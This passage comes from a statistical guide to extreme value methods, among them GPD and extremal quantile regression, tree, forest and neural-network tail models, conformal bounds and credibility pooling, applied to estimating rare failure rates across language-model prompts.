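Here β holds the spline coefficients, S_k measures the roughness of the k-th curve, and λ_k sets how heavily to penalize that roughness. As λ_k grows, a typical spline approaches a straight line. Chavez-Demoulin and Davison applied the model to extreme winter temperatures in the Swiss Alps and found that the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of air pressure over the ocean, strongly influenced them. They measured uncertainty with a bootstrap, refitting the model to simulated data.

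Northrop and Jonathan objected that the complexity of this approach had led to rather arbitrary thresholds, and used simple polynomials instead. Youngman's software addresses the objection by using quantile regression to fit smooth thresholds. It also chooses the penalties λ_k that make the observed data most probable, averaging over the possible spline coefficients. The Fort Collins analysis set the threshold at the 99th percentile of temperature for the time of year, modeled the scale with a spline, and kept the shape constant.

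The software also handles rounded data, which is useful when an automated judge scores in half points. It treats a score of 3 as a value between 2.75 and 3.25, and uses the probability of that interval as the score's contribution to the likelihood.

Smooth models can also let the shape vary with the covariates. *Modern extreme value statistics for Utopian extremes* (2023) describes a data challenge entry that used splines for both scale and shape, above a threshold from additive quantile regression. The task was to estimate the value that one observation in 10,000 would exceed, for each of 100 combinations of covariates. A developer estimating rare failures across prompts has much the same task, often at even smaller probabilities. Trees and neural networks can replace the splines when there are many covariates.

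### Bank losses by business line

The best-known application to categories comes from banking. Chavez-Demoulin, Embrechts and Hofert studied losses from fraud, system failures and similar events in *An Extreme Value Approach for Modeling Operational Risk Losses Depending on Covariates* (2016). The details below come from a 2014 presentation of the work. The database held 1,387 events that the media had reported since 1980, of which 950 had a known loss. The number of known losses in each of the ten business lines ranged from 12 to 226.

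The model combines a Poisson regression for how often losses occur with a GPD regression for how far they exceed a threshold of £11.02 million, the median loss. Maximum likelihood estimates of the GPD's scale σ and shape ξ tend to be negatively correlated, which can keep an algorithm that updates them in turn from converging. To avoid this, the team replaced σ with ν = log((1 + ξ)σ), whose estimate is approximately uncorrelated with that of ξ.

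They compared models of increasing complexity and selected one in which the loss frequency depends on business line and, through a smooth curve, on year. The scale also depends on business line and year, while the shape ξ depends only on business line. In 80% of cases, the estimated ξ was at least 1, which implies a tail so heavy that the average loss is infinite.

Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues note that an earlier study with a much larger database also found infinite-mean tails. The differences between business lines are less certain. Even if all 12 losses in the smallest line had passed the threshold, a shape estimate near 1 would have had a standard error of about 0.6. The database also lacked the size of each company, so an apparent business-line effect could be partly due to company size. The number of losses rose over the years, probably because reporting improved. Counts of AI failures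 from user complaints could rise for the same reason.

In *Modeling operational risk depending on covariates*, Embrechts, Mizgier and Chen added features of the companies as covariates. Companies with more of certain internal control weaknesses had more severe losses. The model fitted past losses better than one without covariates, but this does not show that it would have predicted later losses.

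### A model for prompts

No one seems to have published a GPD or GEV regression with features of language-model prompts as covariates, though this is based on only a short search of preprints. Zhou fitted one tail per language model, and Jones and colleagues fitted one line per set of prompts. The model below is therefore an untested proposal.

Let L be the base-2 logarithm of the context length divided by 4,000 tokens, so that L rises by one each time the length doubles. Let T be 1 for sessions with tools and 0 for the rest. For each language j other than English, let D_j be 1 for prompts in that language and 0 otherwise. The model is

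u(x) = a₀ + a₁L + a₂T + a₃LT + Σ_j c_j D_j

log σ(x) = β₀ + β₁L + β₂T + β₃LT + Σ_j δ_j D_j

ξ(x) = ξ

with u(x) the 95th percentile from quantile regression. The interaction term LT lets long contexts have a different effect when the model can use tools. This is plausible, because an agent that loses track of its instructions can do more damage if it can delete files. With ten languages, the model has 27 coefficients in total.

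Suppose English prompts have ξ = 0, β₀ = 0, β₁ = 0.05, β₂ = 0.2 and β₃ = 0.1, and the failure level is always 10 above the threshold. In practice, this distance would shrink wherever the threshold rises. Each doubling of the context raises the scale by 5% without tools and 16% with them.

| | Scale at 4,000 tokens | Failures per million | Scale at 32,000 tokens | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
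| Without tools | 1.00 | 2.3 | 1.16 | 9.1 |
| With tools | 1.22 | 14 | 1.92 | 270 |

Without the interaction, long sessions with tools would fail about 44 times per million, one sixth as often. But estimating the interaction takes a lot of data. Its total effect on the log scale at 32,000 tokens is 0.3. If the test uses only these four combinations, with 100 exceedances from each, the estimate of that effect has a standard error of 0.2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level, the test needs about 350 exceedances per combination, or 28,000 prompts in all.

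The model also omits interactions between language and tool use. If tool-using sessions fail badly only in Thai, the Thai coefficient would average over sessions with and without tools, and the model would underestimate the failure rate of Thai sessions that use tools.

### Checking the residuals

Exceedances from different prompts have different distributions under this model, so they cannot share an ordinary goodness-of-fit plot. Transforming each one by its own fitted tail solves this:

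Rᵢ = (1/ξ(xᵢ)) · log(1 + ξ(xᵢ)yᵢ/σ(xᵢ))

At ξ = 0 the residual is yᵢ/σ(xᵢ). For any ξ, it equals minus the logarithm of the fitted probability of a larger exceedance. If the model is right, that probability is uniform between 0 and 1, so the residuals follow a standard exponential distribution whatever the covariates. The developer sorts the n residuals and plots the i-th smallest against −log(1 − i/(n + 1)). The points should lie close to a line through the origin with slope 1.

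Hofert and colleagues judged this plot acceptable overall for the bank losses. They noted that the result depends on the threshold, and that they had too few losses to try a threshold as high as the 90th percentile.

A single plot for all prompts can hide a bad fit in a small category. In the earlier two-category example, B made up 1% of prompts and its exceedances averaged 2, compared with 1 in A. A pooled exponential gives residuals that average 0.99 in A and 1.98 in B. The overall average is still 1, and only 1% of the residuals come from B. A separate plot for B would show points along a line almost twice as steep as it should be. Northrop and Jonathan likewise drew separate plots for individual sites. For prompts, the developer should make a separate plot for each language, with and without tools, and also plot the residuals against context length.

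The threshold should be checked separately from the residuals. If 5% of scores are supposed to exceed it, then 1,000 prompts from any category should produce about 50 exceedances, give or take 14. A category with 90 has a badly fitted threshold, even if its residuals look exponential.

Residuals can test the tail only as far as the data reach. The largest of 500 standard exponential residuals is typically between 6 and 7. In the table above, the failure level corresponds to a residual of 5.2 for long sessions with tools, so 500 exceedances from such sessions would include about three failures. For short sessions without tools, it corresponds to a residual of 10, which only about one exceedance in 22,000 would reach.

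## Quantile regression in the far tail

GPD regression uses quantile regression only to set its threshold. Econometricians also use quantile regression on its own to estimate extreme quantiles. For prompts with given covariates, the τ-quantile of a severity score is the score that a share 1 − τ of those prompts exceed. At τ = 0.9999, that share is one prompt in 10,000.

### The check loss

Let x hold a prompt's covariates, with a leading 1 for the intercept. The usual model makes each quantile linear in them:

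Q(τ | x) = x′β(τ)

The developer estimates β(τ) by minimizing the check loss, the same loss used to set the GPD threshold. It weights a score's distance from the line by τ if the score is above the line and by 1 − τ if it is below.

Quantile regression fits separate coefficients at each level τ, so it allows tool access to raise the 99th percentile and leave the 90th unchanged. In GPD regression, σ(x) and ξ(x) describe the whole tail, so the fit at the 99th percentile largely determines the estimated effect of tool access at the 99.99th.

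But without an assumption about the tail, the method cannot reach beyond the data. Let n be the number of test prompts, x̄ their average covariates, and k = n(1 − τ) the number of scores that should lie above the fitted line. Apart from a constant, the total check loss equals

k·x̄′β + Σᵢ max(yᵢ − xᵢ′β, 0)

The first term penalizes a high line and the second penalizes scores above it. If the model has only an intercept and k is below 1, the best fit is the highest score. A test of 1,000 prompts therefore gives the same estimate for the one-in-10,000 prompt as for the one-in-a-million prompt.

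### Intermediate and extreme levels

Chernozhukov (2005), in *Extremal quantile regression*, worked out how the estimates behave as τ approaches 1. At intermediate levels, where τ rises slowly enough that k keeps growing with the sample size, the estimates are approximately normal, with a variance that depends on ξ and the covariates.

At extreme levels, k stays near a fixed number however large the test, so a handful of scores always determines the fit. After rescaling, the estimated coefficients converge to the z that minimizes

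k·μ′z + Σᵢ max(Jᵢ − Xᵢ′z, 0)

This is the check loss again, with μ as the expected covariates and random points (Jᵢ, Xᵢ) in place of the highest scores. For a heavy tail, Jᵢ = Γᵢ^(−ξ)·Xᵢ′c, where Γᵢ is the sum of i independent standard exponential variables, Xᵢ is a random draw of the covariates, and c describes how they change the spread of the tail. Chernozhukov treats the lower tail, so the signs here are reversed.

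The resulting distribution is not normal. With no covariates, k = 1 and ξ = 0.5, the highest score falls between 0.58 and 4.4 times the true quantile in 90% of large samples, a range that a symmetric confidence interval describes badly. Chernozhukov simulated 500 observations with very heavy-tailed errors and five coefficients, at a quantile level where k = 12.5. The extreme-value approximation almost matched the true distribution of the estimates, while the usual normal approximation missed its asymmetry and thick tails.

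In *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models*, Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val (2009) give a rule of thumb for choosing between normal and extreme-value inference. If k scores lie beyond the quantile and d indicators split the sample evenly, each coefficient depends on about k/d of those scores. They suggest extreme-value inference when k/d is below about 30, or below 15 to 20 with continuous covariates. For an indicator that covers a small share of the sample, k/d should be replaced by k times that share. A language with 1% of 10,000 test prompts has only about five scores above its 95th percentile, so normal intervals for its coefficient are unreliable even at that quantile.

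### Intervals from subsamples

The ordinary bootstrap, which redraws the sample with replacement, fails at extreme quantile levels because the redrawn samples reuse the same few extreme scores. About 63% of the redrawn samples contain the original maximum.

Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val instead refit the model to much smaller subsamples, at a level that leaves the same number of scores beyond the quantile. Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts and wants an interval at τ = 0.999, where k = 10. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji, 2016) suggests subsamples of about 50 + √n prompts, which is 150 here. To leave ten of the 150 scores beyond the quantile, the developer fits the 93.3rd percentile in each subsample. The developer then subtracts the full-sample estimate of that percentile, which has about 667 scores beyond it. Dividing each difference by the gap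 between two nearby fitted quantiles in the subsample puts the differences on a common scale without estimating ξ. The spread of these scaled differences gives the interval at τ = 0.999.

In simulations with 500 observations and seven coefficients, these 90% intervals covered the true value close to 90% of the time. Intervals based on a normal approximation covered it much less often at extreme quantiles when the tails were heavy. The theory assumes that extreme scores do not cluster, and fifty variations on one prompt template would violate that assumption.

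Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val applied the method to very low birthweights, between 250 and 1,500 grams, among babies born to black mothers in the United States in June 1997. Only 635 of the mothers, or 1.9%, had received no prenatal care. The method's 90% interval for the effect of receiving no care ran from about zero to −800 grams, and the normal interval was half as wide. For most other coefficients, the normal intervals were at most 15% narrower. Smoking had a strong negative effect on typical birthweights but no detectable effect on the lowest ones. Chernozhukov and Fernández-Val note that this could reflect which mothers chose to smoke. A category that contains 2% of the prompts poses the same statistical problem as the mothers without prenatal care.

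### Extending the quantiles by a power law

To go beyond the data, the developer has to add an assumption about the tail. Wang, Li and He (2012), in *Estimation of High Conditional Quantiles for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, estimate intermediate quantiles by regression and extrapolate from them. For a heavy tail, with ξ > 0, quantiles at two high levels τ₀ < τ satisfy approximately

Q(τ | x) ≈ Q(τ₀ | x) · ((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ

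Wang and Li (2017), in *Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles*, describe a version in which the covariates shift all the upper quantiles by the same amount. The developer estimates that shift at one or several intermediate levels and subtracts it from every score, leaving residuals e. The Hill estimator then gives ξ as the average of log(e/e₀) over the k largest residuals, where e₀ is the next largest. Finally, the developer extrapolates from e₀ using the power law and adds the shift back. For daily rainfall around Chicago, Wang and colleagues reported more stable estimates of the chance of heavy rain.

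A more flexible version fits several intermediate quantiles and estimates ξ from their ratios at a given x. For example, suppose the severity score is answer length in tokens. For one combination of covariates, the fitted 95th, 97.5th and 99th percentiles are 2,000, 2,500 and 3,200 tokens. The tail probability falls by a factor of 2 from the first level to the second, and by a factor of 5 from the first to the third, so a simple estimate is

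ξ = [log(2,500/2,000) + log(3,200/2,000)] / [log 2 + log 5] ≈ 0.30

The length that one answer in 100,000 exceeds is then 2,000 × (0.05/0.00001)^0.30, or about 26,000 tokens.

The Hill estimator's standard error is about ξ/√k. At ξ = 0.3, it needs 36 exceedances for a standard error of 0.05, while the GPD shape estimate needs about 680. The Hill estimator is more precise because it assumes a power law in the score itself, but this makes its result depend on where the score's zero lies. If the log also counted a fixed 1,000-token preamble, the three percentiles would be 3,000, 3,500 and 4,200. The estimate of ξ would fall to 0.21, and the extrapolated answer length, excluding the preamble, would fall to about 17,400 tokens. A GPD fit would not change if its threshold also rose by 1,000.

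Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Kaji give a formula that avoids this dependence by extrapolating from the gap between two quantiles. With q = 1 − τ, and Q now written as a function of q, the upper-tail version is

Q(q | x) = Q(q₀ | x) + [(q₀/q)^ξ − 1]/(1 − 2^(−ξ)) · [Q(q₀ | x) − Q(2q₀ | x)]

As ξ approaches zero, each halving of q adds the same amount to the quantile. The formula therefore also suits exponential tails, such as the one Jones and colleagues assumed for elicitation probabilities. Like the formula, the estimate of ξ must not depend on where the score's zero is set. The Pickands estimator meets this requirement because it uses ratios of gaps between quantiles.

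Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the formula to 1,738 daily returns of Citigroup stock. Only about nine returns fell below the 0.5% quantile, and the model had seven coefficients to estimate. The direct and extrapolated coefficients at that quantile differed widely. The coefficient for a fall in Citigroup's own stock the day before was −2.2 when fitted directly and −4.8 when extrapolated from the 5% quantile. For a fall in the financial-sector index, the two estimates had opposite signs (−1.0 and 1.1). They did not test which estimates were closer to the truth, and they note that the extrapolation is only as good as the tail model.

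### From a quantile to a failure rate

A developer usually starts with a failure level z and wants the probability of exceeding it. Solving the power law for that probability gives

P(Y > z | x) ≈ (1 − τ₀) · (z/Q(τ₀ | x))^(−1/ξ)

In the token example, suppose an answer of more than 20,000 tokens counts as a failure. The table shows how the results change if ξ is off by 0.05, with the 95th percentile fixed at 2,000 tokens.

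| ξ | Length that one answer in 100,000 exceeds | Failures per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 17,000 | 5 |
| 0.30 | 26,000 | 23 |
| 0.35 | 39,000 | 69 |

Over this range, the extreme length changes by a factor of 2.3 and the failure rate by a factor of 14. The interval for the failure rate can therefore be wide even when the interval for an extreme quantile is narrow.

The developer also has to convert each category's quantiles to exceedance probabilities before averaging over categories. In the earlier two-category example, category A made up 99% of use, with exceedances averaging 1, and category B made up 1%, with exceedances averaging 2. Their one-in-a-million quantiles lie 10.8 and 21.6 above the threshold. The average of these quantiles, weighted by use, is 10.9, but about three prompts in a million exceed that level. The true overall quantile is 12.7.

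### Crossing and linearity

Because each level has its own coefficients, the fitted quantiles can cross. Let L again be the number of times the context length has doubled from 4,000 tokens. If the fitted 95th percentile is 2 + 0.5L and the 99th is 4 + 0.2L, the lines meet at about 400,000 tokens. Beyond that point the fitted 99th percentile is below the 95th, which is impossible for true percentiles, and the estimate of ξ from their ratio turns negative. Sorting the fitted quantiles restores their order but does not correct the lines. Quantiles from GPD regression cannot cross above its threshold, because it fits a complete distribution at each x.

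Assuming that quantiles are linear in the covariates also restricts how ξ can vary. Making an event ten times rarer multiplies its quantile by about 10^ξ. If ξ rises steadily with context length, this factor curves upward, so quantiles that are linear in context length at one level are not linear at a level ten times rarer. Wang and Li conclude that linear quantiles are rarely compatible with a ξ that varies with the covariates. *Causal Inference for Heterogeneous Extreme Quantiles with Heavy-Tailed Outcomes* (2026) likewise finds that in a linear model the covariates can change the level of the extreme quantiles but not ξ. A model whose only covariates are an indicator for each category is an exception, because it fits each category's quantile separately.

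*Estimation of Extreme Conditional Quantiles Through Power Transformation* (Wang and Li, 2013) relaxes this restriction by fitting lines to a power or logarithm of the score, then converting the quantiles back to the original scale. On a log scale, for example, ξ can vary linearly with the covariates. *Nonparametric smoothing for extremal quantile regression with heavy tailed distributions* (2019) replaces the lines with smooth curves. For data with many covariates, *High-Dimensional Extreme Quantile Regression* (2024) adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients and assumes linearity only in the upper tail.

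### Choosing between quantile and GPD regression

In their 2017 survey, Wang and Li compared the methods on four kinds of simulated data, with 2,000 observations in each sample. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in the estimated 99.5th percentile. The linear method is Chernozhukov and Du's, from 2008, and the last column shows Wang and Li's transformation method.

| Simulated data | GPD regression | Linear quantiles | Transformed quantiles |
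|---|---|---|---|
| Linear quantiles, constant ξ | 9.3 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Pareto tails, log ξ linear in the covariate | 23 | 35 | 25 |
| Quantiles linear after a log transform, ξ varies | 265 | 314 | 181 |
| Fréchet distribution, ξ varies irregularly | 7.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 |

GPD regression did badly on the first kind of data partly because Wang and Li let its shape vary with the covariates when the true shape was constant. A constant shape would probably have given more accurate estimates. In the third row, the standard errors (171 for GPD regression and 204 for transformed quantiles) are larger than the gap between the two methods. The comparison involves little extrapolation, because about ten of the 2,000 observations lie above the 99.5th percentile.

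Quantile regression is the better choice when a developer wants to estimate a level instead of a failure rate and has enough data near that level. An example is the token limit that only one answer in 1,000 should reach. Quantile regression can also show whether a covariate's effect changes between the 90th and 99th percentiles, which a GPD regression with a high threshold would miss. The power-law extension suits positive scores with a natural zero and a heavy tail, if ξ is similar across prompts.

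GPD regression is usually better than quantile regression for estimating how often scores pass a distant failure level. It gives the probability directly and allows tails that are exponential or have a maximum. Zhou's logit-transformed toxicity scores had no heavy tail, for example, so a power law with positive ξ would overstate how often extreme scores occur. A developer can still use quantile regression to check the GPD model by comparing the two methods' estimates of the 99th percentile in each category that has enough data.

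## Boosting, forests and neural networks for conditional tails

A regression model for the tail requires the developer to decide in advance which covariates interact. Boosted trees, random forests and neural networks can find interactions in the data, and statisticians have adapted all three to the GPD. The evidence for these methods comes from simulations and from data on weather, rivers and wages, not from language models.

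### Threshold first, then tail

All three methods work in two steps. A flexible quantile regression first estimates a threshold u(x) for each prompt, at an intermediate level τ₀ such as the 80th percentile. A second learner then estimates σ(x) and ξ(x) from the scores above the threshold by minimizing the GPD deviance, the negative of the log-likelihood used in GPD regression. The GPD formula then gives the probability of failure or any quantile above τ₀, with 1 − τ₀ as the share of scores above the threshold.

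A prompt's threshold should not depend on its own score. Otherwise a flexible learner can raise the threshold around each high score and shrink the exceedance. Velthoen, Dombry and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression*, avoid this with a random forest, which fits each tree to a random part of the data. They predict each observation's threshold using only the trees that were not fitted to that observation.

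The 80th percentile is a low threshold compared with those in the earlier sections. Estimating functions of many covariates takes more exceedances than estimating two numbers, so a lower threshold can be worth using even if it adds some bias. Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, compared several thresholds in a simulation and got the smallest error at the 80th percentile. But a lower threshold also means extrapolating further. Several of the simulations go from one prompt in five to one in 2,000, which is 400 times rarer, while reaching one in a million would mean extrapolating to an event 200,000 times rarer.

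### Trees fitted to the tail

The simplest of these learners is a single tree. It splits the exceedances using yes-or-no questions, such as whether the context is longer than 32,000 tokens, and fits a separate GPD in each final group, or leaf. Farkas, Lopez and Thomas applied such trees to cyber-insurance claims in 2021. *Generalized Pareto Regression Trees for extreme events analysis* (2021) adds a simulation study and an application to natural-disaster insurance data.

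A tree is easy to read, and its leaves can serve as categories, but it predicts poorly when data are scarce. If a tree splits 400 exceedances into eight equal leaves, each leaf has 50, and the standard error of the shape estimate is 0.14 when the shape is near zero. The estimate also jumps at the edge of each leaf. Velthoen and colleagues considered a single tree too limited and combined hundreds of small ones by gradient boosting.

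Their algorithm starts from one GPD fitted to all exceedances and repeats four steps:

1. Draw a random subsample of the exceedances.
2. For each one, compute how the deviance would change with a small change in σ and in ξ.
3. Fit one small tree to the σ derivatives and another to the ξ derivatives, and give each leaf the value that most reduces the deviance (approximated by a single Newton step).
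4. Multiply both trees by small learning rates and add them to the current σ(x) and ξ(x).

A few very large exceedances can make the derivatives explode, so the team limits each leaf's value to between −1 and 1.

The number of trees matters most. With too few, the model stays close to the pooled fit, and with too many, it fits noise. Velthoen and colleagues choose the number by cross-validation, fitting the model to part of the exceedances and computing the deviance on the rest. They repeat this over several random splits because single large exceedances make the deviance unstable. Tree depth determines which interactions the model can represent. Depth zero keeps a parameter constant, depth one gives an additive model, and depth two allows pairs of covariates to interact. Velthoen and colleagues suggest depth two for the scale and depth one, with a lower learning rate, for the shape.

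The first simulation had 2,000 observations and 40 covariates, of which only one mattered. When that covariate was positive, it doubled the scale of a Student's t distribution. About 400 observations exceeded the threshold. Over 1,000 repetitions, boosting estimated the 99th, 99.5th and 99.95th percentiles much more accurately than a tail model without covariates or two kinds of quantile forest that do not extrapolate. Boosting with all 40 covariates had a similar error to Youngman's additive model with four. In a second simulation, where two covariates affected the scale jointly, boosting with trees of depth one did badly because such trees cannot represent an interaction.

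The method has no proof of convergence, because the GPD deviance is not convex in ξ and the existing theory of boosting assumes convexity. Its results can also depend on the starting values. Velthoen and colleagues applied it to nine years of daily rainfall at seven Dutch weather stations. They found the default starting values inadequate and used a common starting shape for all stations instead. The fitted tails then matched the data better than tails without covariates, and were heavier in summer and autumn.

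### Forest weights in a local likelihood

Gnecco, Terefe and Engelke (2022), in *Extremal Random Forests*, use a forest to decide which observations resemble the one of interest. In each tree, the observations that share a leaf with x get equal weights that add up to 1, and the rest get zero. Averaging over the trees gives a weight w(x, xᵢ) for each observation. To estimate the tail at x, the method minimizes

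[1/(1 − τ₀)] · Σᵢ w(x, xᵢ) · Dᵢ(σ, ξ) + λ(ξ − ξ₀)²

where Dᵢ is the deviance of the i-th exceedance, or zero if the score is below its threshold. The last term pulls the local shape toward a common value ξ₀, usually the shape of the pooled fit.

The developer has to tune only the minimum leaf size and λ, again by cross-validation on the deviance. Gnecco and colleagues tried λ values of 0, 0.001 and 0.01 in their simulations, which are weak penalties. By the large-sample formula for the shape's variance, with ξ near 0.25, a λ of 0.01 moves the estimate only about 3% of the way to ξ₀. Moving it halfway would take a λ of about 0.3. Because the first term is in effect an average over nearby exceedances, the penalty is no stronger where there are 20 of them than where there are 2,000.

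On the simulated data with one relevant covariate, the forest performed about as well as boosting, and both stayed accurate as the number of irrelevant covariates grew. The forest also did well when the tail was normal instead of heavy. In more complex simulations, boosting was slightly better at the highest quantiles in two of three cases.

The team also compared the methods on the weekly wages of 65,023 American men in the 1980 census, adding ten columns of random numbers to the real covariates. They fitted each method to about 3,250 men and counted how many of about 29,000 others earned less than their predicted quantile. For the forest and boosting, the counts were close to those expected from the true quantiles, while a GPD with constant parameters did worse at high quantile levels.

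However, the constant GPD did much better when fitted to the logarithm of wages. Adding the same amount to every threshold on a log scale multiplies every wage threshold by the same factor, so groups with high thresholds get larger extremes. A developer should therefore try a simple tail model on a transformed score before fitting a complicated one.

The forest's weights can miss differences that matter for rare failures. In practice, the algorithm grows its trees to separate observations whose 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles differ. If two kinds of prompts have the same score distribution up to the 90th percentile and differ only beyond it, the splitting criterion does not favor separating them, however large the test. Boosting fits its trees to the exceedances themselves, so it can find such a difference if there are enough exceedances.

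Unlike boosting, the forest has a proof that its estimates of σ(x) and ξ(x) converge to the true values. The proof assumes that the threshold is known, that the exceedances follow a GPD exactly, and that ξ is positive at every x. Zhou's logit-transformed toxicity scores had no heavy tail, so they would not meet the last condition. *Generalized random forest for extreme quantile regression* (2025) and *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) continue the theoretical work on this approach.

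### A neural network for river floods

Pasche and Engelke train a neural network to output the tail parameters directly. As in the bank-loss model, they replace σ so that its errors don't mix with those of ξ. Their replacement is ν = σ(1 + ξ). The network also restricts ξ to between −0.5 and 0.7, which prevents wild values early in training.

They also give the network the estimated threshold u(x) as an input. The threshold model learns from all scores, including the many below the threshold, so this input passes some of that information to the tail model. Adding it consistently improved the network's accuracy in their simulations, and it improved boosting too.

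The network takes more tuning than the tree methods. Pasche and Engelke searched over the number and size of layers and the strength of a penalty on the weights, and chose the version with the lowest deviance on held-out exceedances. In three simulations with ten covariates, the network beat boosting and the additive model, and its lead grew at higher quantiles. All methods received the true threshold, so this comparison leaves out errors from estimating it.

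A second version takes a sequence of past observations as input. It again had the smallest error on 7,000 simulated time steps, and the best network kept the shape constant. The penalty on the weights made the predictions less variable but biased the largest ones.

They applied this version to the river Aare in Bern, training it on data from 1930 to 1958 and testing it on data up to 2014. It used ten days of rainfall and river flow to forecast the next day's flow. Before the flood of August 2005, the largest on record there, the predicted probability of exceeding the 100-year level was 920 times its usual value. Issuing a warning at 100 times the usual value would have warned of all four episodes above the 100-year level in the test period, with about 1.3 warnings a year. Overall, slightly more days exceeded the predicted quantiles than should have. A developer could try the same design on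 agent sessions, using earlier steps in place of earlier days.

Each method came first or close to first in its own paper's simulations. Engelke is an author of all three papers, which share some test functions and draw most of their data from Student's t distributions. The results are good evidence that these methods cope with irrelevant covariates and interactions, but weaker evidence about which one to choose for prompts.

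### An upper bound for each prompt

None of the three algorithms comes with a guarantee for finite samples. Conformal prediction can add one to any fitted model by using a second, independent set of data. Suppose a developer has a model for the quantile Q(1 − α | x). On n new calibration prompts, the developer computes the residuals

sᵢ = yᵢ − Q(1 − α | xᵢ)

and adds a high quantile q of these residuals to every prediction. If the next prompt comes from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, its score stays below Q(1 − α | x) + q with probability at least 1 − α, even if the model is poor.

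The standard margin q is the residual with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If α is below 1/(n + 1), that rank is larger than n and the margin is infinite. A finite bound at the one-in-a-million level requires at least 999,999 calibration prompts.

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, instead fit a GPD to the largest residuals. They use the upper end of a confidence interval for the residuals' (1 − α₁)-quantile, where the interval has confidence 1 − α₂. If

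(1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ≥ 1 − α

then the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α. Setting both α₁ and α₂ to α/2 satisfies this. The guarantee now also requires the confidence interval to be correct, so it depends on the GPD in a way that ordinary conformal prediction does not.

A developer can turn such a bound into one on the failure rate. A failure occurs only if the score exceeds its bound or if the bound itself lies above the failure level, so

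P(Y > z) ≤ α + P(bound(X) > z)

The second term is the share of deployment prompts whose bound lies above z, and estimating it takes no further severity scores.

The guarantee holds on average over all prompts and over repeated draws of the calibration set. With α = 0.001, prompts in a category that makes up 1% of use could exceed their bounds 10% of the time if prompts in other categories never did. In the simulations, the method reached the desired average coverage even when its underlying linear model was badly misspecified, but the bounds were then less well adapted to each x.

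Pasche and colleagues tested calibration sets of 1,000 to 10,000 observations with α as small as 1 in 100,000. The most cautious confidence interval, based on the profile likelihood, nearly always gave enough coverage, falling slightly short only with the neural network at the smallest α and the largest calibration set. Using the estimated GPD quantile without a confidence interval often gave too little coverage. But with 1,000 observations and the smallest α, the profile-likelihood computation failed in up to 85% of runs because it had only 50 exceedances. Pasche and colleagues recommend changing the threshold slightly when this happens, or switching to a bootstrap interval.

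The bounds for the Aare were calibrated on ten years of data and tested on 38 years. The extreme bounds met the target at every level with every quantile model tried. But only 1.4 exceedances were expected at the 99.99% level in the whole test period, so the test is weak at the level that matters most.

### Prompt embeddings as covariates

A developer who does not know which features of a prompt matter could use an embedding. This is a list of numbers, often several hundred or more, that a language model computes from a text so that similar texts get similar lists. But a test of 2,000 prompts has only 400 scores above the 80th percentile. With 768 coordinates and ξ = 0, a linear model for log σ(x) can minimize the deviance by setting each prompt's scale equal to its observed exceedance, which only memorizes the sample.

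Boosting worked with 40 covariates and 400 exceedances because only one covariate had an effect. An indicator for that covariate being positive has a correlation of about 0.24 with the logarithm of the exceedance, while the largest chance correlation among the other 39 covariates is typically about 0.12. An embedding may spread the same effect over many coordinates. If the effect is spread evenly over 768 uncorrelated coordinates, each has a correlation of about 0.009, and the largest chance correlation is about 0.17. Trees that split on one coordinate at a time would then mostly fit noise.

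Compressing the embedding first can help. Principal component analysis replaces the coordinates with the few combinations of them that vary most across prompts. It uses no severity scores, so a developer can run it on unscored prompts from real use. But the combinations that vary most, such as those that track topic or language, may not be the ones that affect the tail.

Another option is to predict each prompt's 80th percentile from its embedding and use that prediction as a covariate in the tail model, as Pasche and Engelke do with their threshold. All 2,000 scores then help find the relevant direction in the embedding. This works if prompts with worse typical scores also have worse extremes. It would fail in the earlier example, where categories A and B have the same threshold but B's exceedances are twice as large on average.

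Regularization (penalties, small trees and early stopping) reduces noise by pulling the estimates toward a common tail. Too little or too much regularization distorts the estimated failure rate. Suppose every prompt has an exponential tail with scale 1 and the failure level is 10 above the threshold. If the estimates of log σ(x) have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average estimated failure rate is nearly four times the true rate, because overestimating the scale raises the estimate more than underestimating it lowers it. If instead the true log σ(x) varies across prompts by that much and the model fits a constant, the estimate is about a third of the true average rate.

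Regularization cannot make up for missing data. In a test of 2,000 prompts, a category with 1% of the prompts has about 20 prompts and four exceedances. For the Dutch rainfall data, Velthoen and colleagues required at least 15 exceedances in each leaf of the trees for the scale and 45 in each leaf of the trees for the shape. With those settings, no leaf could contain only that category, and its estimated tail would come mostly from other prompts.

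Cross-validation might not reveal the problem either. Suppose the four exceedances come from category B. Even if the developer compared the pooled tail with B's true tail, the pooled tail would have the lower deviance on those four exceedances about 30% of the time. Using the pooled tail would still make the estimated overall failure rate far too low.

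## Sharing information between categories with few failures

A flexible learner with only four exceedances from a category bases its estimate of that category's tail mostly on other prompts, but the developer cannot easily see how much it relies on them. Partial pooling makes this reliance explicit. It estimates each category's tail by combining the category's own data with data from the other categories, giving more weight to the category's own data as its exceedances accumulate. Insurers worked out the basic formula, hydrologists developed a version for floods, and statisticians later built both ideas into Bayesian models.

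### Credibility

An insurer setting a premium for a small client has few claims from that client and many from similar ones. American actuaries handled this with the credibility formula:

estimate = Z · (the client's own average) + (1 − Z) · (the collective average)

Z lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much to trust the client's own record. The actuaries often used Z = V/(V + k), where V is the volume of business and k is a constant. Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, derived a formula of this kind without assuming any particular distribution for the claims or for the differences between clients.

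The derivation carries over to tail shapes. Suppose the true shapes of the categories vary around a mean m with variance ω², and that a category's estimated shape ξ̂ has sampling variance v. Among all estimates of the form a + bξ̂, the developer wants the one with the smallest expected squared error. Setting a = (1 − b)m removes the average bias and leaves an error of

b²v + (1 − b)²ω²

The first term is the noise that the estimate lets in, and the second is the real difference between categories that it ignores. The sum is smallest at

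b = Z = ω²/(ω² + v)

Bühlmann and Straub extended the method in 1970 to clients with different amounts of data.

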